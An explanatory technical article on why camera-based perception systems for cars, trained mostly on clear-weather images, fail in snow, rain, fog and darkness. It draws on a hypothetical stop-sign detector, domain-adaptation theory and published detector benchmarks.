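# Training data that covers only favourable conditions as a cause of failure in deployed perception systems

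## How a perception system learns from example images

A perception system is software that uses readings from a camera, a radar or a lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses) to identify what is present, such as a stop sign ahead. Cars use perception systems to read signs, follow lanes and avoid pedestrians. Most of today's systems learn from examples rather than from rules written by engineers. To build a system that recognises stop signs, engineers collect photographs, mark the signs in them, and let a program adjust itself until its output matches the marks. How well the finished system works therefore depends on which photographs they collected. Adverse conditions, such as rain, snow, fog, glare and darkness, change how a scene looks to a sensor. A system trained only on photographs of dry roads in daylight can fail in these conditions and cause injuries on the road.

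A hypothetical company trains a stop-sign recogniser for cars using only photographs of signs on clear days. It sells the product in a country with snowy winters, where a sign may have snow stuck to it and be seen through falling snow in poor light. Researchers have published several datasets much like this company's.

### Labels, training and testing

A perception system learns from labelled images, which are images that a person has marked with the correct answer. For *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026) labelled 750 road images by drawing a tight rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object and naming its class. They disregarded objects smaller than 20 by 20 pixels. This produced 3,169 boxes in eight classes, including "stop sign".

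The recogniser is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds images through the network a few at a time. After each batch, it compares the output with the labels, works out which way each weight should move to reduce the error, and moves it slightly. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) made 100 passes through 12,424 images of clear daytime driving.

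A network can do well on the images it was trained on and badly on new ones. Engineers therefore keep a test set of images out of training and report the network's score on those. Mahin and colleagues used a test set of 3,563 clear daytime images, along with 1,757 validation images for choosing between versions of a model.

Research on reading traffic signs usually splits the job into detection, which finds the signs in a road image, and classification, which decides which sign each one is (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking*). *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2011) provides more than 50,000 small images for classification, each cropped to a single sign, which programs must sort into 43 types. Its companion dataset for detection, *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark* (Institut für Neuroinformatik),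 contains 900 whole road scenes, each with zero to six signs.

Detection is hard partly because signs are small. At 200 metres a sign may cover only 10 by 10 pixels, according to Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*. A detector can also miss a sign entirely, whereas a classifier given a cropped sign always assigns it some type, right or wrong. If the detector misses a stop sign, the car drives on as though the junction had none. The company's recogniser is a detector with a single class.

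A detector outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1 with each box, and the engineers choose a threshold below which the software discards the box. Gohari and colleagues set theirs at 0.5, reasoning that a lower value would let in false alarms and a higher one would miss distant or partly hidden objects. The score may not match the probability that the detection is correct. Mahin and colleagues check this by sorting detections into bins by confidence and comparing the average confidence in each bin with the share of detections that were correct. If a stop sign detector is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 boxes with a confidence near 0.8 contain a real stop sign.

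### Precision, recall and mAP50

Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the system finds. If TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses, then precision = TP / (TP + FP) and recall = TP / (TP + FN). Suppose a route has 100 stop signs and the recogniser reports 90, of which 81 are real. Its precision is 81/90, or 0.90, and its recall is 81/100, or 0.81. Recall matters more for stop signs, because the car may run the 19 that the recogniser missed. Some developers instead report the share of objects missed, which is one minus recall. Lazar and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm, who use cameras and lidar together, report an "object miss ratio" of 0.49%.

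Lowering the confidence threshold generally raises recall and lowers precision, so a single pair of recall and precision figures depends on the threshold the engineers choose. The score mAP50 (mean average precision at 50% overlap) removes that dependence. Under mAP50, a reported box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. For example, if the true box is 40 by 40 pixels, a reported box of the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right shares 1,200 of the 2,000 pixels covered, or 60%, and passes. A box 20 pixels too far to the right shares 800 of 2,400, or about 33%, and fails.

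The tester then sweeps the threshold from high to low, plots precision P against recall R, and takes the area under the curve, AP = ∫₀¹ P(R) dR. Averaging AP over the classes gives mAP50, which for the stop-sign recogniser is the AP of its only class. If the recogniser finds 80% of the signs without a false alarm and cannot find the rest at any threshold, its mAP50 is 0.8. Gohari and colleagues use a stricter measure, mAP50:95, which averages the result over overlap requirements from 0.50 to 0.95. It gives lower numbers for the same detector, so comparing one study's mAP50 with another's mAP50:95 is a mistake.

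### The conditions in the data and the conditions of use

The training distribution is the range of situations in the training examples and how often each occurs. The company's recogniser was trained only on daylight images without snow. The operational design domain is the set of conditions (roads, weather, light, speed) in which a maker says its system is designed to work, for example "paved roads, all seasons, day and night, up to 100 km/h". Nothing in the engineering ensures that the training images cover the domain the maker states. If the company describes its product as fit for year-round use, snow is a coverage gap, meaning a condition that occurs in use but is absent or very rare in the training data.

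How much harm a missed sign does depends on who else is watching the road. In driver assistance, a person in the driving seat must supervise the whole time, and the recogniser might show a symbol on the dashboard or brake when the driver does not. In driverless operation, nobody in the car has to supervise, and the car acts on the system's output alone. Other products drive themselves on certain roads and require a person to take over on request. The same recogniser, with the same coverage gap, could be used in any of these products, but fault depends heavily on which one, because a supervising driver has a chance to see the sign that the software missed.

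A car that can drive itself everywhere needs perception that works under any visual condition, as Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) observe in *ACDC*, a dataset of bad-weather road scenes. Existing autonomous cars keep to designated areas, and Gohari and colleagues name unreliable vision in bad weather as an obstacle to expanding those areas.

### Why road datasets lean towards good weather

People choose when and where to record training images. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes images recorded while driving through 50 cities, most of them German, in spring, summer and autumn. The team "deliberately did not record in adverse weather conditions" because they thought heavy rain and snow required specialised techniques and datasets. That was reasonable for a research project that disclosed the decision, but it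 causes problems when later users treat the images as a sample of driving in general. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2020) attributes the good-weather bias of other well-known driving datasets to where and in what season they were recorded.

Labelling is the next obstacle, because people cannot label what they cannot make out. To deal with this, Sakaridis and colleagues drove every bad-weather route again in clear weather and matched the two recordings by GPS. Their annotators first labelled what they were certain of in the obscured image, then used the clear image and the original video to settle the rest. Each image took 3.3 hours on average, or about 13,000 hours for all 4,006 images. Cordts and colleagues report a little over 1.5 hours per fair-weather image. These times do not apply to the company's case, because both teams assigned a class to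 nearly every pixel, which takes far longer than drawing a box around a stop sign. The company would still have difficulty labelling obscured signs.

Collecting images of bad weather also requires driving in it. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick, 2025), a study from the car-parts maker Bosch, describes collecting and labelling such data as "costly and unsafe". Labelling is becoming cheaper, however. Gohari and colleagues labelled only their 750 test images by hand and had a large vision model label the remaining frames from a pool of about 156,000.

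Bijelic and colleagues cite a figure of 0.01% for the share of typical North American driving that takes place in thick fog. They sought out bad weather, driving 10,000 km in Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in February and December, but about 1 million of their 1.4 million frames were still clear. Roughly 10,000 frames showed dense fog, 22,000 showed rain, and some 375,000, about a quarter of the total, showed snow. Natural rarity therefore explains a lack of dense fog in a dataset much better than a lack of snow, at least for a company that sells cars where it snows every year. Such a company could fill much of that gap by sending the same vehicles out in a different month.

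The bias toward favourable conditions varies between datasets and has lessened. *FRED* (2026), a dataset of flooded roads, notes that several collections now include night, snow, rain or fog. The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) finds night and rain in several widely used benchmarks, with fog, snow and glare documented in fewer. In *WaymoQA* (2025), a set of questions about driving scenes, 57.6% concern bright daytime and 1.5% dark night.

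BDD100K, a large American dataset, tags its images by weather and time of day, including snowy, rainy, foggy and night (*Robust Onion*, 2026). The full training set has 69,863 images. Mahin and colleagues took 12,424 clear daytime images from this dataset and deliberately left out the rest to measure the effect of the omission. A developer who did the same for a commercial product would be choosing to have a coverage gap, since they could include the missing images by changing one filter setting.

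Traffic sign datasets have had less of this attention. Gan and colleagues tested a method that identifies signs with a general-purpose model, using standard pictures of each sign type in place of training photographs. The best version named between 85% and 97% of signs correctly on five datasets: the German benchmark, a Belgian one, a Chinese one, and two from the Japanese cities of Yokohama and Sapporo, the latter of which has heavy snowfall. The paper lists as a limitation that all five "were collected under sunny weather", and says that rain, fog or snow may blur the signs and affect performance.

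"Sunny" is probably too strong a description of the German benchmark. Stallkamp and colleagues say their images vary strongly in illumination and weather, and a German autumn may well include cloud and drizzle. But they compiled the benchmark from about ten hours of daytime video recorded in March, October and November 2010, so it contains no night driving and no images from December, January or February.

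### Why a test set from the same recordings cannot reveal the gap

Stallkamp and colleagues randomly assigned each physical sign, with all its images, to either the training set or the test set. A passing car photographs the same sign dozens of times, and consecutive frames are almost identical. If those frames were split between the sets, a network could score well on the test by memorising its training images. Keeping them together does not make the weather in the two sets any different, however, because both sets come from the same drives, in the same months, through the same camera.

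Stricter ways of dividing images into training and test sets have the same limit. Cordts and colleagues kept all images from each city in one set, so the test images show streets absent from training. This tests whether a network works in unfamiliar places. But the dataset has no winter recordings from any city, so no division of its images can measure how well a network performs in winter.

A test set with little or no snow can hide a recogniser's poor performance in snow. Suppose the company's recogniser finds 99% of stop signs in clear weather and 30% in snow. On a test set without snow, it scores 99%. If one test image in a hundred shows snow, the score is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.30, or 98.3%, a dip that most engineers would put down to chance unless they scored the snow images separately. If a quarter of the signs a driver meets in winter are in snow, about the proportion of snowy frames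 that Bijelic and colleagues recorded, the recogniser finds 81.8% of signs overall. Statisticians call this covariate shift: the mix of images has changed, but the recogniser's weights and the correct answer for each image have not.

In the first round of the 2011 competition on the German benchmark, the best network classified 98.98% of test images correctly, against 99.81% for human volunteers. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) reports that networks had overtaken the human test subjects by the second round. The comparison was fair because people and programs worked from the same cropped images, but these were daytime pictures from those ten hours of video, so the result is little evidence of who would read a sign better in a snowstorm.

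Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness testing of AI systems*, trained a network that scored 99.0% on the same benchmark, then altered the test images to imitate things that happen on real roads. Brightening or darkening the whole image evenly did little harm. Lightening some parts of the sign and darkening others did considerably more, and simulated stickers caused the network to fail on a large share of the signs. The 99.0% score could not have revealed these weaknesses. The measure was strict, because an image counted as a failure if any variant within the permitted range produced a wrong answer. None of the alterations simulated snow.

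## Why a model fails in conditions its training data left out

Training changes a network's weights to reduce its errors on the training images. If all of those images show clear days, training never corrects the network's errors on snowy ones. The network still gives an output for a snowy image, but that output can be right only if the patterns it learned from clear images happen to hold in snow.

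### Covariate shift and the training loss

Each image x has a correct answer y, here "stop sign" or "no stop sign". Image x occurs with frequency p(x) in training and q(x) in use, and p(y|x) is the probability that y is the correct answer for image x. Under covariate shift, q(x) differs from p(x) but p(y|x) stays the same. For example, the correct answer for an image of a stop sign with snow over its lower half is "stop sign" in both January and July. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), a test of image recognition under unusual distortions, uses this definition of covariate shift.

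A model can fail on an unfamiliar design as well as in unfamiliar weather. Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, trained 108 classifiers on synthetic images of traffic signs. The classifiers did poorly on pictogram designs absent from their training, although the signs meant the same thing. A person who knows only Austrian signs understands the German versions at first sight.

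Training searches for a network f with a low average loss:

L(f) = Σ p(x) · ℓ(f(x), y)

Here ℓ is the penalty for the difference between the network's output and the correct answer, and the sum runs over all possible images. An image with p(x) = 0 adds nothing to the sum, whatever the network does with it. Suppose two networks give identical outputs on every clear image, but one finds all the stop signs in snow and the other finds none. If the training data contains only clear images, their training losses are equal, and would remain equal after adding another million clear images.

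Which of the two networks the company ends up with depends on things other than its data, such as the network's architecture and starting weights. Researchers call their combined influence the inductive bias. It can help the company because the same weights process clear and snowy images, so a network that copes with clear images will probably cope with a few snowflakes. A low training loss doesn't guarantee this, though, and the further a snowy image is from anything in the training set, the less reason there is to expect it.

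Statisticians have a standard correction for covariate shift, which is to give more weight to training examples that are commoner in use than in training. It rests on the identity

Σ q(x) · ℓ(f(x), y) = Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · ℓ(f(x), y)

Training images can be weighted by their condition's share of the images in use divided by its share of the training set. If snow makes up 1% of the training images and 25% of the images in use, each snowy training image counts 25 times and each clear one about 0.76 times. If the training set has no snow, the weight is undefined because the divisor is zero, and there are no snowy images to apply it to. Very rare conditions cause nearly as much trouble. With five snowy images among 12,000, each would count 600 times, and the network's behaviour in snow would depend on those five images.

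### What theory can promise

The usual mathematical guarantees that a network's error on future images will be close to its error on a sample assume that both come from the same distribution. They do not carry over to a new one, as *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains. The best-known replacement comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a yes-or-no classifier h, trained under source conditions S and used under target conditions T, they prove that

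ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The left side is the classifier's error rate in the conditions of use, and ε_S(h) is its error rate in the training conditions, which the developer can measure. The divergence d(S, T) measures how different the two sets of conditions are for this family of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the family may disagree at different rates under S and under T, and ½ d is the largest difference between those rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on S and T that any single classifier in the family can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in the family does well in both conditions, and training on S alone cannot be expected to produce a classifier that does well under T.

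For the stop-sign recogniser, suppose the error rate on clear images is 1% and a quarter of the images in use show snow. Neural networks are flexible enough that two of them can agree on every clear image and disagree on every snowy one. They would then disagree on none of the source images and a quarter of the target images, so ½ d is 0.25. The bound is then 0.01 + 0.25 + λ, or 26% plus λ. A recogniser that got every snowy image wrong would have an error rate of 25.75%, which is within the bound. If the target is snowy images alone, ½ d becomes 1 and the bound exceeds 100%.

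There are two further difficulties. The developer has to estimate d from a limited number of images, and the full theorem adds a term for this:

4 √[(2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

Here m is the number of images from each set of conditions, 1 − δ is the confidence level, and V (the VC dimension) is the largest number of inputs that the family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For a network with millions of weights, V = 1,000,000 is a modest figure. With 12,000 images from each set of conditions, the extra term is then about 164, while the highest possible error rate is 1.

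The other difficulty is that λ depends on the correct labels in the conditions of use. A company with enough labelled snowy images to estimate λ could test its recogniser on them instead. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) shows that most of the bounds it reviews contain a term of this kind, which the developer cannot estimate. The survey also lists proofs that learning can be impossible under covariate shift, even when the developer has unlabelled images from the new conditions.

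The theory gives only an upper limit on error, so it does not prove that a recogniser will fail in snow. Ben-David and colleagues do show a practical way to approximate a simpler version of the divergence, which is to train a classifier to tell source images from target images. The company could do this with unlabelled winter footage, and the classifier would surely tell the two apart easily. That result would suggest that the clear-weather score might not hold in winter, but the company could not use it to work out how many stop signs the recogniser would miss.

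### A worked example with two cues

Suppose the recogniser reduces each sign to two numbers, a colour cue and a shape cue. Positive values are evidence for a stop sign, and negative values are evidence against one. In clear weather, every stop sign has the values (2, 1) and every other sign has (−2, −1). Colour is the stronger signal, but either cue alone would classify every training example correctly.

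A linear classifier multiplies each cue by a weight, adds the results, and reports a stop sign if the total is positive. Many pairs of weights work on the training data. A common way of choosing between them is to take the maximum-margin classifier, which puts the boundary between the two classes as far as possible from the nearest example. Here it weights colour and shape 2 to 1:

score = 2 × colour + 1 × shape

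A classifier that weights colour and shape in the ratio 2 to 1 has a margin of √5, or about 2.24, compared with 2 for one that uses colour alone and 1 for one that uses shape alone. Ordinary step-by-step training gives the same ratio if both weights start at zero, because each step changes them in proportion to the cue values, 2 and 1.

Clear-weather stop signs score 5 and other signs score −5. When wet snow hides most of the red on a stop sign but leaves its octagonal outline sharp, the colour value falls to −1 and the shape value stays at 1. The score is then 2(−1) + 1 = −1, so the classifier misses the sign, although a classifier using shape alone would have found it.

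If the training set also includes this example and its mirror image, a sign of another type with cue values (1, −1), a classifier that weights colour 2 to 1 over shape gets both wrong. The new maximum-margin solution gives colour zero weight and relies on shape alone. It works in snow, but its margin in clear weather falls from 2.24 to 1. Two examples are enough only because this recogniser has just two cues. A real network has to build its cues from pixels and would need far more.

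Some conditions absent from training do no harm in this example. At dusk, the colour value might drop to 0, giving a stop sign the features (0, 1). The original classifier scores it 1 and still detects it, although it never trained on dusk images. A coverage gap leads to a miss when the new condition turns a heavily weighted cue into evidence for the wrong answer.

### Shortcuts, overfitting and label errors

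Colour in this example is a shortcut, a cue that gives right answers on the training data but is not what makes them right. Colour is relevant, since stop signs are red by regulation, but the classifier gives it enough weight to override an intact shape.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes shortcuts from overfitting by the kind of image on which a network does badly. An overfitted network does well on its training images but badly on new images of the same kind, as it would if it had memorised individual photographs. A network that relies on a shortcut does well on both, and badly only on images that differ systematically from them. A network that has learned the intended rule does well on all three kinds of image. An ordinary test set contains only new images of the same kind as the training images, so it exposes overfitting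 but not shortcuts.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures with the same layout correctly, but when the researchers varied the positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location instead of shape. Both location and shape matched the labels in the training pictures, so nothing in them indicated which one the researchers wanted the network to use. The network's inductive bias also mattered, because a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in the image, could not have taken this shortcut.

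Label errors are a separate fault. If an annotator marks red advertising boards as stop signs, the network learns to do the same, and someone who checks the labels can find the mistake. In the two-cue example, an audit of the labels would find nothing wrong, because every label is correct and the defect lies in which images the company collected.

A larger dataset does not necessarily remove shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues point out that even very large collections still link objects to their natural surroundings. For example, people mostly photograph cows on grass. Similarly, adding ten times as many clear-weather photographs of stop signs would still show the red colour and octagonal shape together.

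In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, describes a system that learns to treat anything yellow as a road sign because its fair-weather training data contains nobody in a yellow raincoat. He adds in a footnote that his team found this type of failure in an early perception system, which had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing and whose training data apparently lacked rain and construction zones. The link between yellow and road signs is a plausible explanation for this trouble rather than something observed. If signs are the only bright yellow things in the training images, colour separates them from people perfectly. In this case the gap in weather data affected detection through clothing, so the system could have failed to detect a person in a yellow raincoat even after the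 rain had stopped.

### New combinations of familiar things

Koopman argues that adding examples of each missing element (snow, raincoats, darkness) is not enough, because a combination can be new even when every part of it is familiar. Any good training set will include pedestrians, poles and stop signs. A car should stop at a fixed stop sign and proceed when the way is clear, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the sign. But if a construction worker is holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it round. The two images may differ only in whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

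In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions, on combinations of object and image style missing from its training data. They trained a version of it on photographs of many kinds of object and sketches of only some of them, then tested it on sketches of the rest. It named 19.2% of them correctly, no better than the 19.5% achieved by a version trained on almost no sketches. When the training sketches instead showed objects that were not among the possible answers in the test, accuracy rose to 27.1%. This is probably because the first version had learned to treat every sketch as one of the objects sketched in its training data.

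The same thing could happen to a company that adds winter images carelessly. If it records its snow footage on motorways, where there are no stop signs, every snowy image in the training set will be labelled "no stop sign", and the network could learn to treat snow as evidence against one. Nobody appears to have tested this for stop signs, but it follows from the training loss, which falls when the network uses any cue that predicts the labels. Snow images alone may not help, so the company needs images of stop signs in snow.

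### Why confidence can stay high

A network can be confident about an input that is unlike its training data. In the two-cue example, a standard way to turn the score into a probability of "stop sign" is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). An ordinary sign of another type scores −5, which gives a probability of 0.7%, so the classifier is 99.3% confident that it is not a stop sign. A stop sign covered in enough snow to lower its colour cue to −4, while its shape cue remains 1, scores −7. Nothing in the training data resembles this sign, yet the classifier is 99.9% confident that it is not a stop sign, which is more confident than it is about the examples it trained on.

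A detector can be overconfident on snowy images because its confidence score measures which side of the class boundary an input falls on and how far from the boundary it is, not how close it is to the training examples. Training on clear images cannot correct this, because overconfidence on a snowy image adds nothing to the loss. A detector can be well calibrated on clear images but badly calibrated in snow.

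*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown et al., 2026) measured the effect on a small traffic-sign classifier trained on 19,610 clean images. In the heaviest simulated snow, the average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy was more than 30 percentage points. According to the paper, such networks often remain highly confident in their wrong answers.

A detector like the company's usually reports nothing when it fails this way. A stop sign with a very low score falls below the confidence threshold, and the driver gets no warning of uncertainty because the system did not register any. Koopman regards this as a central difficulty for driverless cars that call a remote human operator when they register uncertainty, since a car that is confidently wrong will not make the call.

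### Whether practice on one distortion protects against another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found that training the networks of the time on some kinds of distorted image did not make them robust in general, so a developer could not cover a few conditions and expect the rest to follow. They trained networks to sort images into 16 categories, such as dog, car and chair, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Networks trained on one distortion beat human observers at recognising images with that distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did little better than chance on images with uniform noise. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white and uniform noise randomly changes the brightness of every pixel, but people find the two much alike.

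Adding variety to the training data did not solve the problem. Networks trained on every distortion in the set except one type of noise were 11% to 14% accurate on the omitted noise. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%, so the task was possible. The results show that the networks learned narrow rules, but the noise in these tests was computer-generated, unlike weather, and harsher than most of what a car camera records.

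Developers now often start with a large pretrained model, a network already trained on hundreds of millions of web images, and adapt it to their task. Li and colleagues note that the web already contains blurred, noisy and bad-weather pictures, so a high score on the older tests may only show that a model was trained on those conditions. They therefore made six artificial distortions that rarely appear online, such as rebuilding an image as a mosaic of other pictures. The best of the 58 vision models they tested matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers overall, a large change from 2018.

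Training on specific distortions greatly improved performance on them. One large model scored 99.8% on undistorted images, 45.2% on mosaics and 24.6% on images covered with stickers. After further training on these distortions, it scored 80.6% on mosaics and 67.4% on stickers. Li and colleagues caution that the retrained model probably relied on cues a person would not use.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of CLIP's apparent robustness comes from training on the kinds of image it is tested on. The researchers trained one version on 57 million photographs and another on 57 million images drawn at random from the same web collection, which also included drawings and paintings. The two were about equally accurate on photographs. On drawings and paintings, the version trained only on photographs scored 17.8% and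 the other 39.6%. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with drawings and paintings raised the 17.8% score to 40.8%. The researchers expect the same pattern for other kinds of image but did not test weather.

In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on images altered by nine types of common edit, including changes to brightness and contrast. They found that the models were generally not robust and that the edits reduced accuracy in tasks that relied on the models' output.

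The near-total failures of 2018 are therefore a poor guide to large current models, which can handle some distortions absent from their training data. Much of their success still comes from coverage. If the company built its recogniser on a pretrained model, it would probably do better in snow than one trained from scratch on clear images, because the web has plenty of pictures of snowy streets. Far fewer of those pictures will show a half-covered stop sign from a moving car at dusk. The company would need to test on winter images to find out how much pretraining had helped.

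### When snow hides the answer

Covariate shift assumes that the correct answer for each image stays the same. This holds for a stop sign partly covered by snow. It also holds when snow covers the whole face but leaves the outline visible, because in most countries only stop signs are octagonal. The assumption fails when snow hides the outline too and the camera records a white lump on a post.

Suppose that, along the company's winter routes, 10 of every 100 such lumps are stop signs and the other 90 are other signs. The images are indistinguishable, so p(stop|x) is 0.1. A recogniser that ignores all of them misses 10 stop signs, and one that reports all of them as stop signs raises 90 false alarms. A network could learn the 10% figure from thousands of labelled examples, but not which lumps are stop signs. The figure also varies by place, because town centres and country roads have different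 mixtures of signs. In the clear-weather training data, a blank white shape on a post might be the back of a sign or an empty board, but never a stop sign, so p(stop|x) would be 0 there. This is no longer covariate shift, because p(stop|x) now depends on where and when the image was taken.

If such images are common, λ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound cannot be close to zero, because even the best classifier gets some of them wrong. A larger model does not help either. *Robust Cross-Modal Foundation Model Perception for Underwater Robots under Degraded Visual Conditions* (2026) makes the point that pretrained models cannot recover information that scattering or blur has destroyed in murky water. The system in that study adds sonar to the camera. A car would similarly need information from outside the sign's image, such as a map or the layout of the junction.

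The retraining experiment by Li and colleagues suggests a way to tell whether a model fails because the images lack the information it needs or because its training data left out such images. They retrained their model on the distorted images, and the large gains showed that much of the information needed to classify them had survived. The company could do the same with partly covered signs. If training on them restores most of the lost accuracy, the images contained enough information and the original training set was at fault. If accuracy stays low, the cause is less certain, because the images may lack the information or the network may have needed more examples.

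## What experiments show about models trained in clear weather

Theory does not predict how much accuracy a clear-weather model will lose in snow, so researchers measure it. They train a detector on clear-weather images, then test it on bad-weather images without retraining it. In November 2026, Mahin and colleagues published such a test, which used real photographs to evaluate five detectors of vehicles and people in four adverse conditions. Most experiments on traffic signs are older and use rain and snow added with video-editing software.

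### Five detectors trained on clear days

Mahin and colleagues trained each detector on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, then tested it on 490 fog, 1,661 rain, 496 snow and 487 night images from ACDC. Three of the detectors are YOLO models, which predict every box in an image in a single pass. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one. DETR uses a transformer to relate all parts of the image to one another.

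YOLO11m, the best of the five detectors in clear weather, had an mAP50 of 0.68 on clear images, 0.69 in fog, 0.52 in rain, 0.52 in snow and 0.32 at night. Across all five, fog lowered the detector's clear-weather score by at most 3%, rain by 19% to 35%, snow by 16% to 24%, and night by 50% to 63%.

Faster R-CNN kept the largest share of its clear-weather score, 80% on average across the four conditions, against 75% for YOLO11m. YOLO11m is still the better choice for a carmaker on these figures, because it scored higher in every condition. DETR scored only 0.28 in clear weather, which suggests that the training settings shared by all five detectors did not suit it. Mahin and colleagues trained each detector once, from a single random seed, so small differences between detectors mean little.

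The averages do not show the large differences between classes. The table gives YOLO11m's mAP50 for each class, with the number of labelled objects in the test images in brackets.

| Class | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.83 (39,711) | 0.83 (2,134) | 0.78 (7,197) | 0.84 (2,371) | 0.65 (2,000) |
| Bus | 0.62 (754) | 0.69 (23) | 0.30 (200) | 0.26 (68) | 0.14 (57) |
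| Truck | 0.63 (2,205) | 0.66 (401) | 0.50 (553) | 0.39 (173) | 0.06 (22) |
| Person | 0.64 (4,242) | 0.57 (238) | 0.49 (1,826) | 0.58 (778) | 0.42 (829) |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

In snow, YOLO11m's score did not fall for cars, but it fell by 10% for people, 38% for trucks and 58% for buses. The clear training images contained 139,549 cars, 16,784 people, 7,424 trucks and 2,732 buses, so the classes with fewer examples had larger losses. Mahin and colleagues suggest that cars hold up because they are large and have a distinctive structure, but buses are larger still, and the number of training examples fits the results better. Four classes are too few to establish a rule, and the order is less consistent in rain and at night. Still, it is plausible that a network with few examples of a class learns a narrower version of it, which a change in the weather disrupts more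 easily.

Some of the most dramatic figures are based on very few objects. Each of the three YOLO detectors found 5 of the 22 trucks at night. If the 22 were independent observations, a 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 10% to 43%, but several may be the same truck in different frames. YOLO11m found 59% of trucks in clear weather, so the drop at night is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

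The average gives each class equal weight, so those 22 trucks count as much as 2,000 cars. For cars and people alone, YOLO11m's average falls from 0.74 in clear weather to 0.53 at night, a loss of 27% instead of 54%. Half of the 54% loss therefore depends on 79 buses and trucks. The 27% loss is still serious, and it is based on 2,829 objects.

YOLO11m did worse at detecting people at night almost entirely because it missed more of them. Its recall for people fell from 55% in clear weather to 36% at night, while its precision, the share of its detections that were correct, stayed at about 0.75.

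### Confidence in bad weather

Mahin and colleagues also measured the average gap between a detector's confidence and its accuracy. For the YOLO detectors, the gap stayed below 0.03 in every condition and was slightly smaller in bad weather than in clear weather. For Faster R-CNN, it rose from 0.20 in clear weather to between 0.24 and 0.28. DETR's gap reached 0.58 at night, but it was already 0.44 in clear weather. Confidence can therefore become less reliable in unfamiliar weather, but it does not always do so.

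The YOLO figures include only the boxes that a detector reports, so a pedestrian it misses has no confidence score and cannot widen the calibration gap. At night YOLO11m had a gap of 0.014 while missing 64% of the people. An engineer who relied on calibration alone would conclude that night driving was no harder than daytime driving.

### Separating the weather from the place and the camera

The clear test images show American roads, while the adverse ones were taken in Switzerland with a different camera, so the location, the camera or the weather could lower a score. A change of dataset can lower it even when the sensor stays the same. Lazar and colleagues trained a sign detector on recordings from 14 European countries, where its mAP50:95 was 0.55. On their own recordings from more than 60 countries, made with identical sensors, it was 0.38. This 31% fall is larger than that of any of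 the five detectors in snow.

ACDC's matching clear-weather recordings offer a way to deal with this problem, because a tester could score a detector on the same road in clear and bad weather, through the same camera. Mahin and colleagues instead compared snowy Swiss roads with sunny American ones. If YOLO11m would have scored 0.80 on clear Swiss roads, snow lowered its score by 35%, not 24%, and fog lowered it by 14% instead of not at all. If it would have scored only 0.60, snow lowered its score by 13%.

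The fog result partly makes up for the missing comparison. The fog images come from the same country and camera as the snow and night images, yet the detectors did about as well on them as on American roads in clear weather. Unless fog makes objects easier to find, the new country and camera cannot have done much harm on their own. The weather and the light therefore probably caused most of the loss in snow and at night, although the routes also differed between conditions.

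Fog is also a real example of an untrained condition that lowered the average score only a little. The score for cars was 0.83 in both clear weather and fog, and a sample of 2,134 cars is large enough to take the result seriously. Dusk was a similar case in the two-cue example.

All five detectors did 9% to 13% worse on people in fog. The average doesn't show this because YOLO11m's score for buses went up, on a sample of 23. The fog scenes may also have been easier in other ways. They contain about 4.4 labelled cars per image, compared with 11.2 in the clear training images, and fewer cars usually means fewer that overlap or are far away.

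The labels could make a detector seem better in fog than it is. Matching photographs taken in clear weather helped ACDC's annotators label obscured buildings and signs, but could not show a car hidden by fog, because that car had gone by the time of the clear drive. If no annotator labels such a car, missing it does not lower the detector's score. The score of 0.69 could therefore greatly understate the danger of thick fog on a fast road.

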